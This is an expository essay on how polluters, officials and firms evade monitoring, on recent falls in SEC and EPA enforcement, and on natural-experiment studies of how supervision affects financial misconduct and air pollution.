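Pollution is easier to study because it leaves physical traces. The Clean Air Act requires every county to keep fine particles in its air below national limits. A county that fails faces stricter rules for its factories and may lose federal highway money. State and local governments run the monitors used to determine whether a county passes. Many monitors sample the air only one day in six, mainly to save money, and the EPA publishes the dates a year in advance.

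In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) checked whether the air was different on the other five days, using satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 for the areas around 1,193 of these sites. The satellite passes over every day and estimates the amount of particles in the air from how they scatter and absorb sunlight. Pollution was 1.6 percent higher on days without monitoring, a gap about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends.

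Hardly anything else in nature or the economy follows a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the likely cause. Zou found no gap in pollution between those same days around monitors that ran every day. After the authorities shut down monitors at 490 sites, the gap there disappeared because pollution rose on the formerly monitored days, while it did not fall on the others. Polluters or local officials had apparently been reducing pollution on monitored days rather than shifting it to other days.

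The average gap is small, so monitors that sample only the cleaner day in six understate average pollution by about 1.3 percent. But the gap exceeded 7 percent when a county's readings in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and it disappeared when the air had recently been clean. If a 7 percent gap lasted for the whole period over which the EPA averages its readings, a county whose air actually averaged 15.5 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre would record about 14.6 and pass the limit of 15 that applied at the time.

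Individual factories would find this hard to organise, since they usually do not see the previous month's readings and cannot control what their neighbours emit. Local governments have the readings, and they can ask residents to drive less and save energy when they expect bad air. Zou found that they were 10 percent more likely to issue such a warning on a monitored day. The increase amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so it cannot explain much of the gap, but it suggests that some officials considered the monitoring calendar. Monitors that ran one day in three showed almost no gap, so sampling twice as often might remove most of the problem.

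Officials can also turn a monitor off. In September 2013, aides to the governor of New Jersey closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing days of traffic jams. Around the same time, a pollution monitor on a firehouse in nearby Jersey City was offline for 13 days, its longest gap since the state had installed it a decade earlier. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) uses Jersey City's 21 public air quality alerts between 2007 and 2014 as a record of when officials expected dirty air. It finds that the monitor was about a third less likely than usual to collect data on those days.

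They then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors across the country. Some monitors will fail on bad days by chance, so the researchers compared each one's record with the results of assigning alerts to random dates. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. Within the same state, a monitor was 64 percent more likely to look suspicious if its county was already breaking the national limits. A monitor can usually miss a quarter of its required samples in each three-month period without consequence, which makes it easy to skip bad days.

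EPA officials suggested to Mu and colleagues that local staff might be taking monitors offline for maintenance to prepare them for high pollution. The researchers replied that such maintenance would make the monitors miss the peaks they were supposed to record. Under either explanation, the problem may not be widespread. The researchers set out to find the worst cases, and most of the monitors they tested did not stand out. Readings from neighbouring monitors also suggest that pollution was above the level of the daily limit on only 2.7 percent of the days the suspicious monitors missed.

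The people who run a monitor may also misreport pollution levels, as private auditors did in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Strategic Capture of Monitors (2026)* describes Chinese cities where outside companies run the air monitoring stations. After a company won a contract from the local government whose air it was measuring, reported levels of fine particles fell by 6 percent, while satellites detected no change.

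Volkswagen went further and built the deception into its cars. Every car sold in the United States needs an EPA certificate, which depends on meeting emissions standards in a test. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company installed software in certain diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them. In normal driving, the cars gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs. The affected models go back to 2009, but the EPA did not accuse the company until September 2015. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that regulators found the software after an independent analysis.

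These methods of evasion need different remedies. Keeping monitoring dates secret would make it hard for a county to clean up its air only on monitored days, and filling in missing days with estimates from nearby stations would reduce the benefit of switching a monitor off. Neither secrecy nor more frequent tests would have exposed Volkswagen, because the cars' software detected when they were being tested. Regulators had to measure the cars' emissions in ordinary use or inspect the software.

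### Violations that agencies know about

Even when an agency discovers a violation, it may do nothing about it. The Environmental Integrity Project's *Environmental Enforcement Plummets in the First Year of Trump's Second Term* covers plants that the EPA lists as serious offenders. Almost 700 had "high priority" violations of air pollution law going back nearly three years, and 12 percent of these plants had faced enforcement action in the past year. More than 3,000 had been in serious breach of the Clean Water Act for at least three years, and 2 percent of these had faced enforcement action in the past year. The group campaigns for tougher enforcement, but the figures come from the EPA's database. They do not show how much harm each plant was doing.

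Leaving known violations unpunished weakens deterrence. If a third of violations are detected and the agency penalises half of those, an offender faces a one in six chance of a penalty, and by Becker's condition the penalty must exceed six times the gain to deter the offence. If the agency penalises only 12 percent of known offenders, the chance falls to one in 25. The SEC's record on accounting is not as bad, but it also leaves many cases to others. From 2001 to 2014 it published an average of 54 accounting enforcement releases a year, while shareholders filed about 220 class actions.

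### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Both agencies have recently brought fewer of the kinds of cases that attract the most attention. The SEC filed 348 enforcement actions in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 (SEC, November 2026), down from 456 in fiscal 2025 (SEC, April 2026). The 2025 total was already the lowest in at least 20 years, according to Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen (2026), three lawyers at Sidley Austin.

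The size of the latest fall depends on which actions one counts. The 2025 total included 84 actions against companies that were late with their filings, a category missing from the 2026 total. Both totals include "follow-on" cases, which mostly bar people from the industry after a court has ruled against them. "Standalone" actions, which are a better guide to new work, fell from 303 in 2025 to 235 in 2026. *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (Randall, 2026) reports that cases against public companies and their subsidiaries fell from 56 to 16, the fewest since the database it cites began in fiscal 2010.

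Dollar totals are no more reliable as a measure. The SEC won orders for a record $17.9 billion in fiscal 2025, but Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud* (2026) notes that $14.9 billion of it came from a judgment in one old case over Robert Allen Stanford's Ponzi scheme. The amount the SEC returned to investors rose in 2026, when almost every other figure fell.

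| SEC measure | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 456 | 348 | −24% |
| All actions except late filers | 372 | 348 | −6% |
| Standalone actions | 303 | 235 | −22% |
| Actions against public companies and subsidiaries | 56 | 16 | −71% |
| Money ordered | $17.9 billion | $1.1 billion | −94% |
| Money ordered, without the Stanford case | $3.0 billion | $1.1 billion | about −64% |
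| Money returned to investors | $262 million | $731 million | +179% |

The picture for the EPA is similar. The Justice Department, which sues polluters on the EPA's behalf, filed 16 civil suits in the year after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025. According to the Environmental Integrity Project, that was 76 percent below President Biden's first year and 81 percent below the first year of Trump's earlier term, which implies about 67 suits in 2021 and about 85 in 2017. Settlements of such suits fell to 40, from 112 in 2021. But the EPA can also settle cases administratively, without going to court, and by the end of September 2025 it had settled more of these than in the same months of 2021 or 2017. Nearly 40 percent of them concerned two kinds of rule, on planning for industrial accidents and on drinking water. Whether enforcement appears to have risen or fallen therefore depends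 on whether one counts administrative settlements or lawsuits.

Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said in November that actions and penalties "are not the only or most telling measures" of success. In April the agency accused its previous leadership of bringing cases to "run up numbers". Its main example was 95 actions, with $2.3 billion in penalties, against firms that failed to keep records of staff messages on unapproved channels. The SEC said these cases identified no direct harm to investors. It also said the fraud cases it now prefers can take two years or more to produce results.

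This argument has some merit. An agency can raise its count by pursuing many easy cases, and a single case against the next Madoff would be worth more than all of them. But the numbers do not yet show a shift toward fraud in large companies. Half of the 16 actions against public companies in 2026 concerned false or misleading company reports, up from 39 percent in 2025, but the number of such cases fell from about 22 to about 8. In 2025 the SEC also brought 68 percent fewer accounting and auditing cases than the year before, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Actions Against Accounting and Auditing Firms and PCAOB Enforcement Activity Fall*. If the SEC is right about how long fraud cases take, the counts for 2027 and 2028 should recover.

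Chance events also affect enforcement totals. Brattle's *First Half of FY26 SEC Enforcement Activity* (2026) found 92 actions between October 2025 and March 2026, against an average of 225 for the same months in earlier years, and attributes part of the drop to low staffing and a six-week government shutdown. Comparing these months with the previous year is also misleading, because the SEC's former leaders rushed out cases before leaving office in January 2025.

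### What would show whether harm rose

The number of enforcement actions is a product of three things:

actions = violations × share detected × share of those that the agency pursues.

Suppose an agency detects a third of 1,000 violations and acts on 30 percent of those, bringing 100 cases. If it brings 75 the next year, violations may have fallen by a quarter, or they may have risen to 1,500 while the agency's chance of finding and pursuing each one halved. Tips from the public are just as ambiguous. According to a headline in Financial Planning's *SEC finds little to celebrate in record $18B penalty haul*, tips and complaints to the SEC rose as enforcement fell, which might mean there was more fraud or just that more people reported it.

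A useful measure of harm must not depend on how strictly the agency enforces its rules. Satellite readings provide such a measure for air pollution. Researchers can compare how readings changed after 2025 around plants that lost the most oversight and around plants where oversight changed little, much as others have studied earlier periods when the EPA relaxed its enforcement. Plants' own reports are less reliable when inspections are rare, and some are no longer being collected. The Environmental Integrity Project notes that the administration has cancelled a programme that required large emitters to report their greenhouse gas emissions.

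To measure fraud, the SEC could choose a random sample of public companies each year and have outside accountants examine their books as closely as the new auditors examined Andersen's former clients. The share with serious problems would give an estimate of how common fraud is that did not depend on how many cases the agency brought. The audits would be expensive and would miss some frauds, but repeating them in the same way every year would at least show whether the problem was growing. Without such audits, the effect of the fall in enforcement may stay hidden for a long time, because frauds that began in 2026 will enter the figures only when someone exposes them.

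## Natural experiments in financial oversight

The fall in SEC enforcement since 2025 is too recent for anyone to measure its effect on conduct. But researchers have treated several earlier abrupt changes in financial oversight as natural experiments, as Dyck and colleagues did with the collapse of Arthur Andersen. Other examples include an office move that left hundreds of lenders almost unsupervised and a switch in who pays for credit ratings.

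### Savings institutions without supervisors

Thrifts, or savings institutions, take deposits and lend mostly to home buyers. In the early 1980s a federal system of 12 regional banks supervised them. The ninth district covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas, and its supervisors worked in Little Rock, Arkansas. Texas had wanted the office in Dallas since the 1950s, but a powerful Arkansas senator, John McClellan, helped resist the move. He died in 1977, and the office moved to Dallas in September 1983.

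Thirty-seven of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned rather than move. Nearly all of the other 11 were clerical staff or junior assistants. The two remaining field supervisors divided almost 500 institutions across 550,000 square miles between them. Later in the decade, three institutions per supervisor was considered a full workload.

*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) found that, after losing supervisors, thrifts in the district made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital than thrifts in other districts, which faced the same federal rules but kept their supervisors. An earlier version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018), estimated that risky property investments rose by about 7 percentage points of total assets. Many of these thrifts had so little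 capital that even modest losses on the extra investments would have brought them close to insolvency. More of them failed, and their failures cost the deposit insurance fund more, partly because officials took longer to close thrifts that were already insolvent.

Kandrac and Schlusche also tested whether the regional economy, rather than supervision, could explain risky property lending in Texas in those years. They ran the same tests on commercial banks in the district, which lent in the same markets but had a different supervisor, and found none of the same patterns. The timing also points to supervision. In 1986 the head of the system sent 250 staff from other districts to the ninth for a six-week "blitz", and a 2017 version of the study reports that the extra risk-taking stopped once outside help arrived.

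This is probably the cleanest of the financial studies, but the circumstances were unusual. Congress had loosened the limits on thrifts' investments in 1980 and 1982, so the supervisors left just as the thrifts gained new ways to take risks. The district also lost nearly all its supervision for about two years. Losing a tenth of an agency's staff may have a much smaller effect, or none.

### Investment advisers under a new regulator

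The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010, changed oversight less drastically. It made the SEC responsible for hedge funds and other private funds. To free up SEC staff for this, it moved investment advisers with $25 million to $100 million under management to state regulators from January 2012. The advisers' legal duties stayed the same, including the fiduciary duty to put clients' interests first.

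*Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar, 2019) compares 2,089 advisory firms that left SEC oversight for another regulator with 4,683 that stayed with the SEC and managed less than $1 billion. In an average year between 2009 and 2014, 1.07 percent of individual advisers at these firms received a client complaint. After the change, the rate at the transferred firms rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points relative to the others, or 30 to 40 percent of the average. Across the whole sample, the rate fell from 1.69 percent in 2009 to 0.68 percent in 2014 as the financial crisis receded. The comparison therefore suggests that the transferred firms received more complaints than they would have under the SEC, but not necessarily more than they had before the change.

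In complaints where clients put a figure on their losses, the average was about $284,000, and complaints alleging losses of $100,000 or more rose by 55 percent. Clients also increasingly accused advisers of breaching fiduciary duty or misrepresenting investments.

However, complaints are as ambiguous a measure as tips to the SEC. Reuter (2018) pointed out in *Discussion of "Regulator Jurisdiction and Investment Adviser Misconduct"* that a change of regulator can alter both the chance of detecting misconduct and the number of false alarms. If state regulators were better than the SEC at bringing problems to light, more complaints would be a sign of better oversight.

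The data make this unlikely. Complaints rose most in states with few regulatory staff per adviser, and at branches more than 50 miles from the state regulator. They hardly rose in the quarter of states that had increased their regulators' budgets the most. State regulators also seemed less likely than the SEC to follow a complaint with disciplinary action, although that estimate is imprecise. Nearly all of the increase came from firms that mainly served people of modest means, who were probably the least likely to know that the regulator had changed. This makes it less likely that complaints rose because clients trusted the states less and became more watchful.

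The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Once the SEC had fewer advisers to oversee, it may have watched the remaining ones more closely, which would widen the gap even if the transferred firms behaved no worse. Charoenwong and colleagues call the magnitude "suggestive" for this reason. They got similar results when they compared the transferred firms only with mid-sized firms in New York and Wyoming, which stayed with the SEC because New York did not examine advisers and Wyoming did not regulate them. This rules out differences between mid-sized and larger firms as the cause, but it does not rule out closer SEC oversight of the firms that stayed.

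The study also does not show that states are worse regulators in general, because Congress had in effect moved the advisers to regulators with too few staff. Most states gave their regulators no more money for the extra work, and state governments controlled the registration fees from the new firms.

### Companies near an SEC office

In *Do the SEC's Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct?*, Kedia and Rajgopal (2011) report that distance also matters for the SEC itself. They studied 331 companies that announced between January 1997 and June 2002 that irregularities had inflated their reported profits. Counties within 100 kilometres of the SEC's headquarters or one of its five regional offices had a smaller share of these companies than of all the country's public companies.

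Kedia and Rajgopal say that distant counties were three and a half times more likely to have such a correction, but this figure appears to rest on an arithmetic error. They estimate that being close to an office reduces the number of misreporting companies in a county by 0.1, and they divide this by 0.028, which is the average per company (331 out of about 11,700), not per county. The average county in the sample had about 0.34 misreporting companies (331 in 985 counties), so the reduction is about 30 percent of the average, which is still large.

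Unlike the thrift and adviser studies, this one involves no change in oversight. The SEC had kept its offices in the same cities for decades, and companies near New York or Chicago may differ from companies elsewhere. Adjusting for industry and company age did not remove the pattern. Corrections that raised profits, which are more likely to fix honest mistakes, showed no relation to distance. But there were only about 60 of these corrections, so the check could easily have missed a relation.

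The result is more convincing because the SEC was more likely to pursue companies close to its offices. An investigation sometimes forces a company to correct its accounts, so if companies everywhere behaved alike, nearby counties should have had more corrections than distant ones.

Counties where the SEC had brought more than two earlier cases also had fewer corrections, while one or two cases made no detectable difference. The earlier cases may have deterred other firms, or the SEC may already have caught the local offenders. Kedia and Rajgopal accept that they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

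Changes to the SEC's network of offices offer a stronger test. Charoenwong and colleagues cite a 2017 working paper by Nguyen and Nguyen, which found that company insiders traded more on private information after the SEC closed a nearby office. A study described on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) compared companies affected by the SEC's 2007 reorganisation with others, before and after the change. The affected companies had less volatile share prices afterwards, but they also spent less on research and development and produced fewer innovations. Risk-taking fell most where managers had more reason to worry about their careers. The study does not conclude that stronger oversight is harmful, but its results suggest that closer monitoring of accounts discourages some risks that investors and the public would want companies to take.

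### Inspecting the auditors

After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the private firms that audit companies registered with the SEC. Its effect is hard to study within the United States because every auditor of a public company came under its oversight. Other countries provide a comparison, because the PCAOB began inspecting foreign auditors in 2005 but some governments refused to let its inspectors in.

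Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors of US-registered foreign companies in countries that admitted PCAOB inspectors with those in countries that did not. The two groups looked alike before the inspections began. Afterwards, the auditors who could be inspected warned more often that a client might not survive, and they reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls more often. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings.

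More warnings do not always mean better audits, since auditors who fear inspectors may issue too many. The drop in earnings manipulation is stronger evidence of better audits, though researchers infer manipulation from patterns in the accounts rather than observe it directly.

The larger problem is that governments chose whether to admit the inspectors. A country that agreed may have been tightening its own financial rules at the same time. Lamoreaux found the improvement in places with and without a local audit regulator, so local audit regulation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but some other reform could still account for the improvement.

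Later studies looked at companies that US rules do not cover but whose auditors the PCAOB inspects because of other clients. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, examined such companies in 55 countries and found that their audits improved after their auditor's first inspection, beyond any effect of knowing that inspectors might come. Shroff, in *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, also reports that the accounts of such companies improve after an inspection. Inspecting a few audits can apparently change how an audit firm does the rest. *Do U.S. Investors Value Foreign Component Auditors?* cites two other studies that link the inspections to greater investor confidence in companies' accounts.

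Cornerstone Research reports that the PCAOB's enforcement activity recently fell along with the SEC's. The foreign studies examined inspections, which can continue when penalties become rarer, but auditors may take inspectors less seriously if a bad report has few consequences. None of these studies tested inspections without a credible threat of punishment.

### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit rating agencies are private companies that judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Until the 1970s, investors paid for the ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, the two largest agencies rated many of the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P.

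Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used Moody's ratings as a benchmark for S&P's on bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid for them, but after S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the interest on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved a typical issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay high fees or had the most to gain from a better rating.

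S&P may have raised its ratings to please its new customers, or its earlier ratings may have been too low. Issuers that pay an agency may give it unpublished information, which could make its ratings more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) studied the same switches and found that agencies became better and faster at predicting default once issuers paid them, compared with agencies paid by investors.

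More recent evidence isolates the conflict of interest better. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) studies loans whose interest rate rises with some downgrades of the borrower but not others. Under a $2.25 billion credit line that Disney took out in 2005, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost the company nothing, but a further downgrade to A− would have cost it up to $225,000 a year. If agencies judged only the risk of default, these costs would not affect their ratings.

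Rating agencies are evidently more lenient when a downgrade would be expensive for the client. When a downgrade would cost the borrower one standard deviation more, the chance of one in a given quarter fell by 0.67 percentage points, or about 25% of the average. The effect was stronger when the agency's rating alone determined the interest rate, and for potentially more profitable clients. It also held when a crash in commodity prices made borrowers' troubles public, so it can't be explained by companies hiding bad news. Among companies with the same rating, those facing costlier downgrades were closer to default. Even so, private information from issuers may well improve ratings overall, as Bonsall argues.

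S&P and Moody's reached large settlements with the US government over the inflated ratings they gave mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis, and both promised to protect the quality of their ratings. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the bias in loan ratings weakened afterwards. The lawsuits concerned mortgage products, so the agencies may have seen little risk of being punished for how they rated ordinary corporate loans.

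The banks that made these loans seem to have known about the bias, because their margin over the base interest rate was about 6 percent higher where the bias was likely to be greater. They were also more likely to sell such loans to mutual funds and other investors, who accepted much less compensation for the risk, so the cost fell mainly on those least able to check, as it did with the advisers.

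Returning to investor-paid ratings would not necessarily solve the problem. An experiment summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that raters can bias their ratings to suit their clients' existing investments, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors. A third option is for the audited firm to neither choose nor pay its auditor, which researchers tried with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

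### Making companies disclose

Companies listed on stock exchanges have had to publish information about their business since 1934. In 1964 Congress extended this requirement to large companies whose shares traded "over the counter", meaning directly between dealers. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006) measured investors' reaction to the change in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*. The share prices of the most affected companies rose about 3.5 percent more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that they were starting to comply.

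Investors apparently thought disclosure was worth more than it cost these companies. They may have expected managers to take less for themselves, in which case part of the gain was a transfer from insiders rather than new wealth. Some companies may also have had good news to report in their first disclosures. The study measures the value investors placed on the rules, so it cannot show how much fraud the rules prevented.

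### Ordinary misconduct and the largest failures

Each of these results could have another explanation, but the alternatives differ from one result to the next. For example, a property boom in Texas cannot explain complaints about advisers in 2012, and better information from bond issuers cannot explain why companies near SEC offices correct their accounts less often. Together, the results suggest that oversight reduces everyday misconduct when it is closer, better staffed or less dependent on the firms it checks. Several of the estimated effects are between about 25 and 40 percent, although they measure different things. These estimates may be somewhat high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect.

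Charoenwong and colleagues found no significant rise in fraud complaints, and they suggest that the transferred advisers became more careless or self-interested rather than criminal. But in their sample of almost 90,000 advisers, only 0.16 percent faced a fraud complaint in an average year, which is too few for a precise estimate. The margin of error runs from a fall of nearly 20 percent to a rise of more than 40 percent, so fraud may have risen as much as other misconduct.

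A fraud like Madoff's would be even harder to detect with these methods. His clients were mostly content until the end, and he worked in New York, where the SEC has an office, so neither complaints nor distance would have identified him. Natural experiments usually compare more oversight with less, but the SEC oversaw Madoff plenty and did it badly.

Banks fail so rarely, especially the largest ones, that *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* uses indirect measures of risk, such as loan losses and swings in earnings. A bank can look safe on these measures and still collapse, as Silicon Valley Bank did.

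Kandrac and Schlusche could study actual failures because the savings and loan crisis began soon after the supervisors left Little Rock. Their method compares one district with others, which removes the effects of anything that happened in all of them, including Congress's decision to let thrifts across the country make risky investments. The comparison shows that losing supervisors made the crisis worse in five states, but not whether better supervision everywhere would have prevented it.

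## Natural experiments in pollution control

American air has become much cleaner since Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970. *Looking Back at 50 Years of the Clean Air Act* (Aldy, Auffhammer et al., 2022) cites EPA figures showing that levels of the six most common air pollutants fell by an average of 69 percent between 1980 and 2019, while the economy nearly tripled. Factories also modernised over those decades, some production moved abroad, and many states had rules of their own, yet some EPA assessments credited the Act with every improvement after 1970.

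Researchers have tried to separate these causes by comparing places and plants that the law treated differently. Most studies of the rules themselves compare counties, while studies of enforcement compare plants that face the same rule but have different histories of inspections and fines.

### Counties that fail the air standards

The Act's national limits cover several pollutants besides fine particles. A county that exceeds the limit for a pollutant is in "nonattainment" for it, and the state must write a plan to clean up the air. In the early 1970s, these plans set emission limits for individual plants in nonattainment counties and required firms to install state-of-the-art equipment whenever they invested heavily there. Existing plants in counties that met the limits faced almost no regulation. Since the late 1970s, a company that opens a large new plant in a nonattainment county has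 also had to offset its emissions, usually by paying existing polluters to cut theirs.

For particulates (dust, soot and other particles), the annual limit was 75 micrograms per cubic metre of air. A county at 76 micrograms had almost the same air as a county at 74, and probably similar industries, but the law treated the two very differently. If pollution then fell much faster in counties just above the limit than in those just below it, the law is the likely reason. Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design.

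Chay and Greenstone (2003), in *Air Quality, Infant Mortality, and the Clean Air Act of 1970*, applied it to 1972, the first year the Act was in force. Between 1971 and 1974, particulates fell by 20 micrograms in failing counties and by 3 in the others. Two-thirds of the drop in failing counties came in the first year, when infant mortality there fell by 3 to 6 percent relative to the counties that passed. Chay and Greenstone conclude that roughly 1,300 fewer infants died in 1972 than would have without the Act.

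Several checks support their reading. In the 176 counties closest to the limit, those that failed and those that passed had similar incomes and infant mortality beforehand, but particulates fell faster in those that failed. There was no such break at the limit between 1969 and 1970, before the law existed. Infant deaths from accidents and homicides, which cleaner air should not affect, were unrelated to the fall in pollution. Less reassuringly, the gap in infant mortality widened again between 1972 and 1974, although the air stayed cleaner. Chay and Greenstone attribute part of this to other changes in the failing counties.

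The timing is a bigger problem. The EPA announced the limit in April 1971, and states did not have to submit their plans until January 1972. Aldy and colleagues doubt that regulations could have cut pollution so quickly. Chay and Greenstone anticipated this objection, noting that sales of electrostatic precipitators, which remove particles from factory smoke, doubled to about $100 million a year in 1971 and 1972. They add that a device ordered in 1971 could have been running in 1972. Firms may have acted as soon as they expected the law.

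Chay and Greenstone also could not find the EPA's original list of failing counties, so they inferred it from pollution readings. Cropper, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the official designations in *Geographic Resolution in Environmental Policy* and found that before 1978 the EPA had classified whole regions, so one county over the limit usually caused the others in its region to fail too. In 1972 this put 2,069 counties, about two-thirds of the total, in nonattainment for particulates, and the EPA did not announce these designations until May of that year. The 75-microgram line therefore separated strictly regulated counties from loosely regulated ones less cleanly than the design requires, although Chay and Greenstone report that their main findings did not change when they classified larger areas.

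Cropper and her co-authors could not show that official status in 1972 had any effect on particulates, because trends in failing and passing areas already differed. When they classified counties by pollution readings instead, the dirtiest counties improved faster after 1972, although earlier trends had been similar. They infer that regulators concentrated on the worst places, regardless of official status. In 1978 the EPA began to classify counties individually, and the number failing for particulates dropped to 433. Official status did have an effect over the following decade, when particulates in those counties fell by 6 to 8 micrograms more than elsewhere. Congress had also toughened the rules for new plants in 1977, so the narrower focus may not explain the entire effect.

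The evidence that pollution fell in the dirtiest counties is therefore stronger than the evidence for the figure of 1,300 lives. Separate evidence links particulates to infant deaths. In earlier work, Chay and Greenstone studied the recession of 1981–82, which cut pollution by closing or slowing factories, and found that a 1 percent fall in particulates reduced infant mortality by 0.35 percent. Their estimate for 1972 was 0.5 percent. If the Act made the air cleaner, it very probably saved some infants, but the number saved in its first year is uncertain.

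### Fine particles after 2005

The EPA set its first limit for fine particles in 1997 and, after years of litigation, began to apply it in 2005. Fewer than a fifth of counties had monitors for these particles, but by then researchers could estimate pollution almost everywhere from satellite images. *What Caused Racial Disparities in Particulate Exposure to Fall?* (Currie, Voorheis and Walker, 2023) matched such estimates to census records of where people lived.

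In the areas that failed the new limit, fine particles fell by about 8 percent relative to other areas. Before 2005 the two groups had followed similar trends. The effect was about half as large when the researchers compared areas within the same state. They prefer this smaller estimate because it excludes the effects of other statewide changes. It may also exclude some of the law's effect, since a state's clean-up plan can improve the air beyond the counties that failed.

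The rule substantially reduced racial inequality in exposure to air pollution. In 2000 the average Black American breathed air with about 1.6 micrograms more fine particles per cubic metre than the average non-Hispanic White American. By 2015 the gap had shrunk to about 0.5, and Currie and colleagues attribute more than 60 percent of the narrowing to the new limit. Black Americans benefited more because they were more likely to live in the most polluted places, which failed to meet the limit. Within those places, pollution fell about as much for White residents as for Black residents. Only about 13 percent of the narrowing came from people moving house.

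### When the comparison group changes too

These studies assume that regulation in failing counties does not affect other counties, but a company can move production from failing counties to passing ones. Gibson (2019), as described by Aldy and colleagues, found that factories within a kilometre of a monitor that recorded particulate levels above the limit cut their air emissions by 38 percent. They also released more pollution into water, which offset about 9 percent of the reduction. The same firms' plants in passing counties increased their air emissions by 11 percent.

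Such shifts can make a rule look more effective than it is. Suppose a firm has two plants that each emit 100 tonnes. A new rule makes one plant cut its emissions to 70 tonnes, and the firm moves some production to the other, whose emissions rise to 110. The difference between the plants is now 40 tonnes, but the firm's total emissions have fallen by only 20. Workers also lose jobs when production moves. Cropper and colleagues estimate that after 1978, counties that failed the particulate standard lost roughly 525,000 manufacturing jobs relative to counties that met it. Some of those jobs will have gone to the other counties.

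Gibson's result also suggests that regulators focus on reducing pollution near monitors. In a 2009 study that Aldy and his co-authors review, Auffhammer, Bento and Lowe found that a county's failing status had no average effect on coarser particles at its monitors, but that these particles fell by 11 to 14 percent at the individual monitors that were over the limit. An official who needs a county to pass has good reason to start with the factory next to the monitor, even if more people live near another factory.

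Rules that apply everywhere bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Limits on car exhaust clean the air in both failing and passing counties, so comparing the two doesn't capture their effect. Aldy and colleagues note that nobody has rigorously measured how the national standards for vehicles and new factories affected air quality. The county studies may therefore miss a large part of what the Act achieved.

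### The puzzle of sulphur dioxide

Sulphur dioxide, which comes mainly from burning coal and oil, shows how much the county comparison can miss. Its concentration in American air fell by about 80 percent over three decades. Greenstone (2003), in *Did the Clean Air Act Cause the Remarkable Decline in Sulfur Dioxide*, tested whether it fell faster in counties designated as failing to meet the sulphur dioxide limit. After he adjusted for differences in earlier pollution, the effect was usually small and hard to distinguish from zero. The clearest result was for 1990 to 1992, when the designation reduced sulphur dioxide by 7 to 11 percent with one statistical method and by about half as much with another.

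Most of these counties were labelled as failing even though their air met the limit. Of the 19 that Greenstone examined for 1990, 12 had not exceeded it at any time in the previous ten years. To remove the label, a state often had to pay for an elaborate model of the local air, which some states could not afford. EPA officials told Greenstone they were willing to relax their oversight of such counties informally. The counties that his comparison treated as strictly regulated may therefore have faced much the same treatment as the leniently regulated ones.

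Greenstone says his results do not measure the Act's effect on the whole country, because the Act also imposed new rules on counties that met its standards. He calls the source of the national decline in sulphur dioxide "a mystery" and thinks those other rules, or state and local ones, are the most likely causes. In the ten counties with readings from as early as 1969, sulphur dioxide was already falling steeply before the 1970 law took effect. Ten counties are too few to settle the matter, but the earlier fall is a reason not to credit the Act with the whole decline.

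### Why factories became cleaner

To explain a national trend, researchers need something other than a comparison between counties. Shapiro and Walker (2018), in *Why is Pollution from U.S. Manufacturing Declining?*, studied the 60 percent fall in air pollution from American factories between 1990 and 2008. They began with arithmetic:

emissions = total output × average emissions per unit of output.

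Between 1990 and 2000, output grew by a third while emissions fell by 35 percent, so average emissions per unit fell by about half (0.65 ÷ 1.33 = 0.49). This average can fall because factories switch to cleaner products or because they make the same products more cleanly. Shapiro and Walker had data on 1,440 types of product, from steel wire to household furniture. They found that almost all of the improvement came from making the same products with less pollution, so the United States did not clean its air mainly by leaving dirty industries to other countries.

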